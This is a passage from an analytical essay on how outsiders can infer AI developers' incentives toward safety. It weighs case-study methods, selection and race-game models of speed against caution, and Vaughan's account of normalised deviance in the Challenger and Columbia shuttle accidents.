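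Copeland's 75 per cent is the share of cases in which he judged that the mechanism had operated, which is more informative than a correlation. For example, in *Backsliding* (2021), a study of 16 democracies that became less democratic, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found that 15 were relatively polarised, but saw clear evidence that polarisation had contributed to the decline in 14. The gap between co-occurrence and mechanism was small in this study, but could be much wider in other subjects.

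Checking every case removes the worry that the researcher picked convenient ones, but critics questioned Copeland's list of crises and some of his causal judgements. King, Keohane and Verba would also object that a list of crises and wars leaves out the periods in which leaders expected to lose trade and no crisis or war followed. The method also can't be used on unobserved developers. Copeland could examine records of what leaders thought, but a researcher who wanted to check all five frontier developers would need access to their internal decisions. With that access, the researcher could check all five and wouldn't need to extend the mechanism from some to the others, but would still need a reason to apply the result to a sixth.

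### What an analyst must know about an unobserved developer

Suppose an analyst wants to apply the claim "competition loosens costly pledges" to an invented developer called Delta. Delta sells AI models to banks, and its wealthy founder owns it and covers its losses. It has promised not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, which takes four months. A rival has just released a model of similar quality. Nobody has studied Delta from inside, so the analyst has to judge whether the claim's conditions are present from the information available.

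1. **The pledge is costly to keep.** The analyst needs to know what Delta would do differently without it. Four months is a long delay in this market, so the condition holds.
2. **A rival can gain from the delay.** The rival has to offer something that Delta's customers or supporters would accept instead. Its model would suit the same banks, so this condition probably holds too.
3. **The people who decide depend on what the rival could take.** Delta's founder can afford to lose customers for a while, and no outside investor can threaten to leave. This is a likely point of difference from the studied companies, and public information doesn't settle it, because the founder may be running short of money.
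4. **They expect the delay to hurt them.** A founder who thinks banks will wait for a tested model has little reason to weaken the pledge. Public interviews are weak evidence of this belief, while an earlier decision to delay or rush a product would be better.
5. **They can change the pledge at an acceptable cost.** The founder controls the company and can rewrite its policy in a day. But suppose Delta's contracts with the banks require the outside tests until the end of next year. Dropping the tests before then would lose the customers that the founder wanted to keep.
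6. **Loosening the pledge is easier than the alternatives.** Delta might pay the laboratory to work faster, or break the promise secretly and leave the text alone. An analyst who knows only that Delta is under pressure can't tell which of these it would choose.
7. **The same rivalry does not also reward caution.** If the rival's model makes expensive mistakes, banks may value Delta's tests more than before.
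8. **The conditions will last as long as the forecast.** The forecast itself can change them if governments act on it. Steel cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that at first helped poor labourers by allowing two rice harvests a year. Landowners then found that machines suited the faster schedule better than hired workers, and wages suffered. A law that made such pledges binding could likewise remove the founder's freedom to rewrite Delta's.

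The contracts block the claim for now, however strong the evidence from Anthropic. Once they expire, much will depend on the founder's finances. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the founder will need outside investors by then, and uses the hypothetical rates of 80 and 20 per cent. The probability that Delta loosens its pledge is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 per cent. Reliable news about the founder's finances would move that estimate to 80 or 20 per cent, a bigger change than another case study of Anthropic would probably produce.

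## The view that competition reveals incentives without a look inside

The forecast for Delta depended on its founder's finances, which an outsider could only guess at. Many economists would try to make such a forecast without those facts. In their view, if rivals, customers and investors punish most choices severely enough, an analyst who knows an organisation's situation can predict what it will do without knowing who runs it or what they want.

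### Selection by survival

Economists in the 1940s argued about whether firms maximise profits. Critics said that managers can't, because they don't know which action would earn the most. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian accepted this but argued that economists could still predict how industries behave, because only firms that make profits survive, whatever reasoning led to those profits.

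He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving a day later, although none of them planned for it. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any traveller changing their mind.

The observer, though, is predicting the overall traffic, not what any one traveller will do on the first morning. Selection likewise supports claims about the developers that survive competition, but it is much weaker evidence of what a newly founded developer will do next month.

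Alchian also claimed less for selection than people often assume. He wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability", so a profitable firm can spend some of its profit on caution and survive. Economists have often gone further. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, explain that economists can model firms as if they maximised profits, because markets favour the firms that best fit their environment. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, call the assumption that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of technology and prices one of economists' "extreme rationality hypotheses".

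Selection may even work against maximisers. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner analysed firms with uncertain earnings in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999). A firm that pays out as much as is best for its owners keeps too small a reserve to withstand bad luck forever, so it eventually fails. A firm that keeps more cash than its owners would like may last indefinitely. If new firms differ enough in how they behave, almost none of the firms that survive after a long time are maximisers.

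### Tight constraints

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational-choice explanations of this kind, which treat people as choosing the best means to their ends, succeed best where constraints leave people little choice. Economists explain the behaviour of competitive firms better than that of consumers, because a firm that ignores profit in a competitive market goes bankrupt, whereas a consumer can get by after a foolish purchase. Similarly, the theory fits political parties in close elections better than it fits voters.

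On this view, an analyst who says that a firm wants profit is describing its position in the market, not anyone's psychology. That suits the study of incentives, but the view applies only to organisations that would quickly lose their place in the market if they didn't pursue profit, which may not include a firm with a secure monopoly.

Some critics of AI companies think that competition constrains developers tightly enough to reveal their incentives, because only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. They argue that few start-ups can pay for the computing power they need, so the money comes from large technology companies and big investors, who expect a return. These backers would hesitate to fund a developer that might hold back a finished model for reasons beyond its own legal liability, and they could fund a less scrupulous one instead. On this view, even a developer founded to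 pursue safety would have to maximise profits or fall behind, so an analyst would learn little from its ideals, legal form and safety framework.

The most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and most of the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI reinstated him within five days. The episode shows that staff and investors together can overrule a board, but not that they would have done so to get a particular model released, or that profit was the staff's only reason.

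The argument also changes Alchian's criterion from realised profits to the profits that investors in AI expect. A developer can lose money for years if investors believe it will eventually be profitable, so its survival depends partly on their beliefs. Investors who thought an accident would destroy the industry might prefer a careful developer.

Competition also selects among developers only if some of them fail, and few frontier developers have. Inflection AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and turned to selling AI to businesses. Its case shows that a developer can stop competing at the frontier, but excessive caution was not the obvious reason.

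### Racing to the precipice

Game theory can reveal developers' incentives before any of them has failed. The analyst writes down what each developer can do and what it would gain from each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this method to a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI.

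Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

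Suppose that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it has made a disaster likelier by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

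s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If all the capabilities are public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. Let s be the leader's safety level and Δ its advantage in capability. To overtake, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s has fallen to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ exceeds e.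 A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely in all these cases, and teams that know nothing are the safest. Adding teams generally makes disaster more likely too, but it can make it less likely when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

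Armstrong and colleagues treat the teams as interchangeable apart from their luck with capability. If their model were right, a finding about one team's incentives would apply to the others, including unstudied ones. But the result depends heavily on e, the level of enmity between teams. With five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, reducing e from 1 to 0.2 lowers the probability of disaster from 80 per cent to zero. Market data don't show how much a founder would mind losing to a rival. The emails and notes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which OpenAI's founders discussed overtaking Google, are evidence about enmity at one developer. The model gives every team the same enmity, and the paper mentions different levels only as a possible refinement.

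### Racing at a loss

A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), makes the trade-off between speed and safety more explicit. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

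They find that dividing the same resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of doom when AGI arrives. Suppose n firms split an industry's resources W equally, and each spends a share a of its part on speed and the rest on safety. Total spending on speed is n × a × W/n, or aW. Adding firms can therefore change the total only by changing a, and in their model it raises a. If a rose from 50 to 70 per cent, for instance, safety spending across the industry would fall from 50 to 30 per cent of W.

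They also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), an account of the paper from the university where two of its authors work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect a firm "whether they're in the market or not".

For example, suppose five firms race for a prize of 100, each with an equal chance of winning. There is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, in which every firm would lose 300 and none would get the prize. Each firm expects 16 from the prize (0.2 × 0.8 × 100) and a loss of 60 from the disaster, a total of −44. If one firm leaves and the chance of disaster falls only to 18 per cent, that firm expects −54, so it does better to keep racing even though it expects a loss. With two firms and a 10 per cent chance of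 disaster, each expects 45 from the prize and a loss of 30 from the disaster, a net gain of 15.

The model offers an explanation of why some executives warn about catastrophic AI while spending billions to build it, whether or not they are sincere. But insincere executives would behave the same way, and so would sincere ones who expected to gain. The difference matters for policy. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. The university's account suggests that extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few firms. An observer who sees only that firms are racing can't tell whether the market is above or below the critical size.

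Economists also disagree about the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who gain by pushing a dangerous activity further but all risk destruction if it passes an unknown threshold. Extra competitors make the players less reckless, although it takes at least two to create the danger. All the players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines whether a level can be an equilibrium. If AI works this way, studying the most careful developers would be a poor way to predict the race, and the most reckless developer may be one nobody has studied.

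### Two developers and a hidden loss

A smaller example makes it easier to see what an outsider has to know. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be fast or careful. If they choose alike, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, while a fast developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. A developer's own risk of an accident is 20 per cent if it is fast and 5 per cent if it is careful, and an accident costs it L. Its expected gains are:

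| | Rival is fast | Rival is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is fast | 50 − 0.2L | 80 − 0.2L |
| Developer is careful | 20 − 0.05L | 50 − 0.05L |

Whatever the rival does, speed adds 30 to a developer's expected prize and 0.15L to its expected cost of accidents, so the developer should be fast if L is below 200 and careful if L is above 200. When L is 100, each developer gains by being fast, but both would prefer a race in which both were careful, because each would then expect 45 instead of 30.

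This example is favourable to the view that competition reveals incentives. An analyst doesn't need to know what a developer thinks about its rival, because the better choice is the same either way. The analyst doesn't need a precise figure for L either. If L is certain to lie between 20 and 120, the developer should be fast, and inside information would add nothing to the forecast. But if every value from 100 to 400 is equally likely, the chance that the developer should be fast is only one in three.

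The prize and the competitors may be public while L is hidden. L depends partly on liability, because a developer can't pay damages that exceed what it owns. Suppose an accident does damage of 1,000. A start-up with assets of 120 may lose little more than 120, so it is likely to be fast, while a large corporation that would have to pay the full 1,000 is likely to be careful. An outsider can estimate a company's assets, but its insurance and its promises to compensate customers may be confidential.

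L also includes whatever else the decision-makers would hate to lose. Some leaders may believe an accident would discredit their life's work, while others may expect the public to forget the accident in a month. Their beliefs about risk matter too. If a developer thinks speed adds 5 percentage points to its accident risk instead of 15, it should be fast at any L below 600.

Ownership can change both what someone stands to lose from an accident and what they stand to gain from winning. An investor with a small stake in many companies has less to lose from an accident at one of them than a founder whose whole fortune is in that company. Someone who owned equal shares in both developers would gain nothing when one won at the other's expense. Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it, so a list of companies may not even show how many independent competitors there are.

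Observed conduct can provide some of the missing information. If a developer chose to be fast and understood its situation, its L was probably below 200, which helps predict its next choice. The same conduct is weak evidence about L at a rival with different owners.

#### If an accident harms both developers

So far, each developer has suffered only from its own accidents. Suppose instead that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and that each developer would lose D if it did. Against a careful rival, being careful lowers the probability of disaster from 17 to 5 per cent, so it is worthwhile if D is above 250. Against a fast rival, being careful lowers the probability only from 20 to 17 per cent, so it is worthwhile only if D is above 1,000.

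Between those values, each developer should do what it expects its rival to do. If D is 500, for example, it should be fast only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be fast. Two pairs of developers in identical markets could therefore behave in opposite ways because one pair trusted each other more. A shared disaster also deters each developer less than a private one. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe has no effect on the decision about when to deploy, however large it is, because it appears in every player's payoff.

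Trust is also central to the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If its rival's technology stayed the same, a firm would keep going as long as further progress raised its profits by a larger percentage than the chance that it would cause a disaster. For example, the firm would accept a 2 per cent risk, but not a 4 per cent risk, of losing everything to raise all its future profits by 3 per cent.

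If each firm immediately sees when the other has stopped, both stop by the point at which this test fails. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria, so we can't predict what the firms will do even from a complete description of the game.

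Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that either would stop.

Past behaviour can also mislead when the situation changes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms pause while their capabilities are only moderately above what society can handle safely, but race once the gap is larger. Someone who saw the pause might think the firms cautious and expect more caution as the danger grew. Competition can also slow developers down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first can lead firms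 to deploy too early, but that they may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to themselves.

### How tight are the constraints?

These models all assume that developers respond to their payoffs. Experiments can partly test how reliably people do so. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race for a prize of 100 that lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. In each round, a player chooses either a safe step, which moves the player forward by 1 at a cost, or an unsafe step of 1.5, which raises the risk of a setback that would wipe out all the player's winnings. Human players varied more in their strategies than language models did. The players were not running companies and didn't have to win to survive, but their choices show that people facing the same rules can behave differently.

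Frontier developers have more freedom than the firms in Alchian's argument because capital has been abundant. A developer with several willing investors can refuse one investor's terms. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon and cut off Chinese-linked customers, and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 also suggest that a leading developer can withstand some delay. This freedom could shrink quickly if investors lost confidence, so a company may have much less of it a year after raising money than it did just after.

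Founder control also weakens the constraint. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't replace him. His view of the risk may therefore influence Meta's behaviour more than an investor's view would at a company with dispersed ownership. An observer can't tell from market structure whether a founder with that much power might use it to delay a model or to take a gamble that other owners would forbid.

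State backing removes the threat of bankruptcy, so a government laboratory can survive without customers, but its government may fear a rival state more than any company fears a competitor. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may apply to nation states, and Tan applies his to the United States and China. The equations are easier to apply to states than the payoffs, because an analyst has to decide what a state gains from being first and whose losses its leaders count.

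Competition also constrains some decisions more tightly than others. A frontier developer that stopped buying computing power would soon fall behind, so outsiders can predict with some confidence that frontier developers will keep buying it. But another month of testing may reduce a developer's lead only slightly. Outsiders can therefore infer much more from competition about whether developers will invest heavily than about how carefully they will test.

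Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good for AI developers, even selfishly. People can behave as if they were in a race even when the payoffs aren't those of a race. If she is right, an analyst who infers from developers' haste that it benefits them is making the same mistake as the developers.

### What models and case studies add to each other

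Reading incentives from behaviour can also be circular. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up three AI labs in a scenario with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Racing labs reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain in 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend this to 69 months. When labs devote half their computing power to research, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Even without a contest for the prize, labs would hurry because they prefer earlier rewards and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Together, these two reasons would justify devoting half their computing power to research only if a month of delay reduced the hazard by no more than 0.0075.

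Gan attributes the rest to the contest and sets its strength so that the labs choose to spend half their computing power on research, a share that is assumed rather than observed. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but the contest's contribution falls to 65 per cent when Gan averages over both orders of removal.

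If labs hurried because their leaders thought the danger was small, the same calculation would attribute the effect of their optimism to competition. At a catastrophe probability below about 11.8 per cent, the two other forces alone are enough to make labs go at least as fast as the scenario assumes. The leaders' beliefs about the danger therefore determine how much of the labs' speed must be due to competition, and internal documents can provide evidence of those beliefs.

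A case study can reveal who made a decision, what alternatives they considered and what they thought they would lose in an accident. In the two-developer example, board minutes might show that the directors expected an accident to ruin the company, or that they expected insurance to cover it. Either finding would be more useful than a better estimate of the prize. A case study can also show that the analyst has chosen the wrong game, perhaps because the developer was waiting to learn from a rival's release.

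Models in turn correct a common weakness of case studies, their tendency to attribute behaviour to character. Suppose a researcher studies two developers, one with a reckless founder and one with an anxious founder, and both rush their tests. The researcher might explain each case separately by the founder's personality. If L is 60 at one and 150 at the other, the example explains both cases the same way and predicts that a liability law raising L to 250 would make both developers careful. A model also helps the researcher see which facts about an unobserved developer are worth finding out. Here the important one is whether its L is above or below 200.

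Robert Bates combined the two methods in *Analytic Narratives* (1998), written with four other social scientists. He studied the international agreement that limited coffee exports and kept prices up for much of the period from 1962 to 1989. The United States helped to enforce the quotas, even though it was the largest importer and paid more for coffee because of them. It did so largely because its government feared that poverty would spread communism in Latin America. Anyone reasoning only from the country's place in the coffee market would have missed this Cold War incentive and expected it to oppose the agreement.

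In a 2000 review of the book, Jon Elster, a philosopher and social scientist, objected that a model's fit with events isn't enough to establish why people acted as they did. He wanted independent evidence of what they believed and intended. That is the evidence an analyst of a secretive AI developer is least likely to have.

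## The view that each organisation must be understood from inside

Interpretive researchers start with what people believed and intended, which is the evidence Elster wanted. They hold that the effect of a budget cut or a rival's launch on an organisation depends on how its members interpret the event, using the rules, habits and vocabulary they share at work. An outsider who ignores that interpretation may find a convincing incentive for an action that nobody inside took for that reason. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of the space shuttle *Challenger* with an explanation based on incentives, but gave it up after reading the archives.

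### The case against NASA's managers

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton-Thiokol, the company that supplied the boosters, had warned NASA that the cold forecast for the morning made a launch risky. NASA went ahead. A presidential commission found that flights had been damaging O-rings for years, and it accused managers of breaking rules and withholding safety concerns from their superiors.

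NASA seemed to have a clear incentive to fly the shuttle more often. Congress had underfunded the programme, so it depended on income from launching commercial satellites. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls the accepted explanation an "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a rule when they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty.

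Vaughan initially thought the Challenger launch looked like "a typical case of misconduct", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She already had a theory that competition and scarcity press organisations to break rules. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, says she chose the launch because she wanted an example from an organisation that didn't exist to make a profit. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She examined the three most controversial alleged violations and, in the thirteenth month of the project, discovered that all three actions had followed NASA's rules.

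The words that shocked outsiders also meant something different inside NASA. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, the agency put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each remaining flight that year. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception, but the commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore". In a 1977 memo, Leon Ray, a NASA technician, wrote that making no change to the booster design was unacceptable, but the commission reported that he had called the design itself "unacceptable". Ray listed possible changes and later joined the team that made them.

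The commission had only three months and searched the documents by keyword. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, it called only the seven who had opposed launching. This selection made the history look like a long struggle between reckless managers and careful engineers. Vaughan found that both groups had agreed to the earlier flights, and that the engineers who objected in January 1986 had written the analyses supporting those flights.

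### How damage became normal

Vaughan replaced misconduct as the explanation with the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see departures from a standard as normal and so don't think they are doing anything wrong.

One was the "production of culture", as she called it, among the people who worked on the boosters. The designers had predicted no O-ring damage, so the engineers treated the first damage as a sign of danger. They analysed it, found a local cause, and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much. The next flights came back safely, which made the decision a precedent. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

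Another cause was the "culture of production", the beliefs about cost, schedule and rules that managers and engineers had learned in their profession and at NASA. Incentives mattered here, but indirectly. They influenced what one manager worried about, though he never decided to risk lives for money. He told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings, because an expensive booster sank if its parachute failed, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

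The third cause was "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's hierarchy and division of labour hide problems even when nobody is concealing them. In NASA's pre-flight reviews, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

All three causes were present the night before the launch. NASA managers expected the Thiokol engineers to support their warning with numbers, and the engineers thought they didn't have enough. After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators, who were not engineers, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the same figures that night but didn't make the comparison. According to Vaughan, all but one of the engineers ended the discussion expecting more damage but not a catastrophe.

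A decision that looks like a response to incentives may come from routine and shared judgement. Suppose an AI developer cuts its testing from eight weeks to six and then to four, and no release causes harm. If its rivals are close, an outsider would probably attribute the cuts to competition. But the staff may have stopped seeing shorter testing as a risk. If the rivals fell behind, a developer that had weighed the added risk against the benefit of releasing sooner would restore some of the testing, while one that had come to see shorter testing as normal might see no reason to.

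The two explanations also differ on what a liability law would do. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a law that raised the cost of an accident to 250 was enough to make both careful. But if a run of uneventful releases convinced their staff that speed added only 1 percentage point to the risk, the developers should stay fast until an accident would cost them 3,000, so the law would not change their behaviour. An economist can model normalisation as a change in beliefs, but has to learn about those beliefs from somewhere other than the market.

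Anthropic's revised pledge fits this pattern poorly, because people who have normalised a departure from a rule don't usually campaign for permission to make it. The company had relaxed some requirements in small steps since October 2024, but Karnofsky spent a year arguing for a new policy, and Anthropic announced the change and defended it.

### Culture or power?

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Most of their corrections were minor, but Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He felt that her explanation left him no capacity to act. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow similarly criticised her for emphasising culture at the expense of power.

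The record of the night before the Challenger launch gives the critics some support. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk privately, and a senior vice president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers then voted, without the engineers, to reverse the recommendation against launching. Some engineers who still objected later testified that management's authority had intimidated them. Thiokol also had an ordinary commercial incentive to approve the launch, because it depended on NASA's business and didn't want to be responsible for a delay.

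Culture and power may explain different things. Normalisation explains well why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings for years, when the engineers themselves thought it was safe. It explains less well why Thiokol's recommendation changed within a few hours, because the engineers who wrote it hadn't changed their minds.

### A second shuttle

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing and opened a hole. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's designers had not predicted the foam problem. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and they later classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within their experience. When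 engineers asked for satellite images of *Columbia*'s wing during the flight, managers refused because they considered foam damage a matter for maintenance after landing.

The resemblance makes it harder to blame individual managers, since different people had taken over in the seventeen years between the accidents. The board also made a comparison that helps separate normalisation from schedule pressure. When engineers found wiring faults and cracked parts in a strut assembly, they saw clearly that these defects could lead to the loss of a shuttle, and NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months. NASA's budget and schedule were tight throughout, so those pressures alone can't explain why it fixed some problems and flew with others.

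Pressure still played a part. After a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, management set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s flight. NASA was trying to launch part of the International Space Station by February 2004. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recalls seeing no sign that the launch deadline had directly affected decisions about *Columbia* until one of the board's investigators found some.

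Vaughan concluded that her theory had "generalized to the second" accident, but the confirmation is weaker than it looks because she influenced the board's findings. Its chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident and recommended its concepts to his colleagues. She testified, joined the staff, and wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. Investigators who already had the idea of normalisation were likely to recognise it in the foam records. Anyone can check the refused images and the in-family label, but the board's choice of explanation is not independent evidence for her theory.

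At the end of her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan had also predicted another accident. The prediction was correct, but other explanations would have made another accident likely too. If each flight had a 1 per cent risk of disaster for purely technical reasons, the probability of at least one disaster in the 88 flights after *Challenger*'s last would be about 59 per cent.

The bigger limitation is that both accidents happened at NASA. The second accident is good evidence that the mechanism can survive a change of staff and a programme of reforms, but we can infer little from it about organisations without NASA's dependence on Congress, its contractors or its experimental spacecraft.

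### Comparing unlike organisations

Vaughan generalises to other organisations by analogy, which she defines as a correspondence in some particulars between things that are otherwise unlike (Vaughan 2008). Most comparative researchers compare hospitals with hospitals or states with states, but she deliberately compares similar events in settings that differ in size, complexity and purpose. Before *Challenger*, she had been comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She also suggests that a theory of dissent could draw on corporate whistle-blowers and prison informers. If the same process appears in such different places, it probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to one of them.

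Vaughan explains each case in full before comparing it with the others, to avoid forcing resemblances between them. A case may turn out to be an example of something other than what it was chosen to show. She chose *Challenger* as an example of misconduct, but concluded that it was a mistake. The result is close to one of Ylikoski's mechanism schemes.

Vaughan suggests that normalisation may also help explain cases where organisations break the law. Executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment knew that it was illegal, but it was normal in their industry. She also cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that people had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. She doesn't claim that calculation never happens, and she says there is little research on how people decide to break rules.

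Her comparisons are open to the objection that Geddes raised about fast-growing countries. Accidents and scandals attract investigators, so researchers rarely see organisations that accepted small departures for years without harm, or that noticed the drift and corrected it. The comparison between foam and wiring faults partly answers this objection, but only within NASA. Researchers could also wrongly apply the concept to any disaster with earlier warnings. They can avoid this by looking for evidence, recorded at the time, that insiders considered their conduct safe and proper. Minutes showing that directors called a test inadequate but released the model anyway would count against normalisation.

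### Who can judge whether a finding transfers

In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), the education researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba gave interpretive researchers a different standard for extending a case, which they called transferability. They argued that researchers cannot say where else their findings hold, because they know only the setting they studied. The researcher's job is to supply a "thick description", detailed enough for others to compare that setting with their own. Someone who knows the new setting then judges whether the two are similar enough for the finding to apply. Lincoln and Guba put the burden of proof mainly on the person who wants to apply the finding.

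This arrangement works well when the reader runs a hospital ward or a school. A safety manager at an AI developer could read about *Challenger* and ask whether anyone still compares test results with the original standard or only with the last release. For an unobserved organisation, there may be no such reader, because the outsiders who want to apply the finding don't know the new setting and the insiders may have no reason to publish their judgement. An analyst can then use Lincoln and Guba's standard to identify what is missing, but the standard offers no way to proceed without it.

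Insiders can also judge badly. After Vaughan testified in 2003, a NASA associate administrator spent two hours on the phone with her denying any similarity between *Challenger* and *Columbia*. He had overseen the reforms after *Challenger*, so he knew both settings far better than most readers could. He later admitted he was wrong. People who have normalised a problem find it hard to recognise the same problem in a description of another organisation. Former employees, or inspectors who visit regularly, may be better readers because they know the organisation without fully sharing its assumptions.

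Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, defended single cases more strongly in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). He argued that one can generalise from a single case, and that researchers overvalue formal generalisation and underestimate the force of a good example. One case can refute a universal claim, as a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. If Vaughan is right, *Challenger* refutes the claim that organisations under pressure take serious risks only when someone has judged the gain worth it. A developer that kept a pledge that put it at a disadvantage, even as close rivals overtook it, would refute the claim that all labs abandon such pledges under competitive pressure, although it would not show how many others would do the same.

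Flyvbjerg also recommended critical cases, which are much like Eckstein's least-likely cases. His example is a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It chose a workplace that met all the safety rules, reasoning that if damage occurred there, it probably occurred at less careful workplaces too. This reasoning depends on solvents affecting workers' brains in much the same way everywhere. Interpretive researchers deny that competition affects organisations this uniformly, so they have less justification than the clinic for extending a result from one case to others.

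Critics often suspect that researchers who spend years on one case will find what they were looking for. Flyvbjerg replied that close study more often forces them to give up their first ideas, as Vaughan did when she studied *Challenger*. Her change of mind makes her account more credible, but it doesn't show that the case was typical.

### How organisations in one field grow alike

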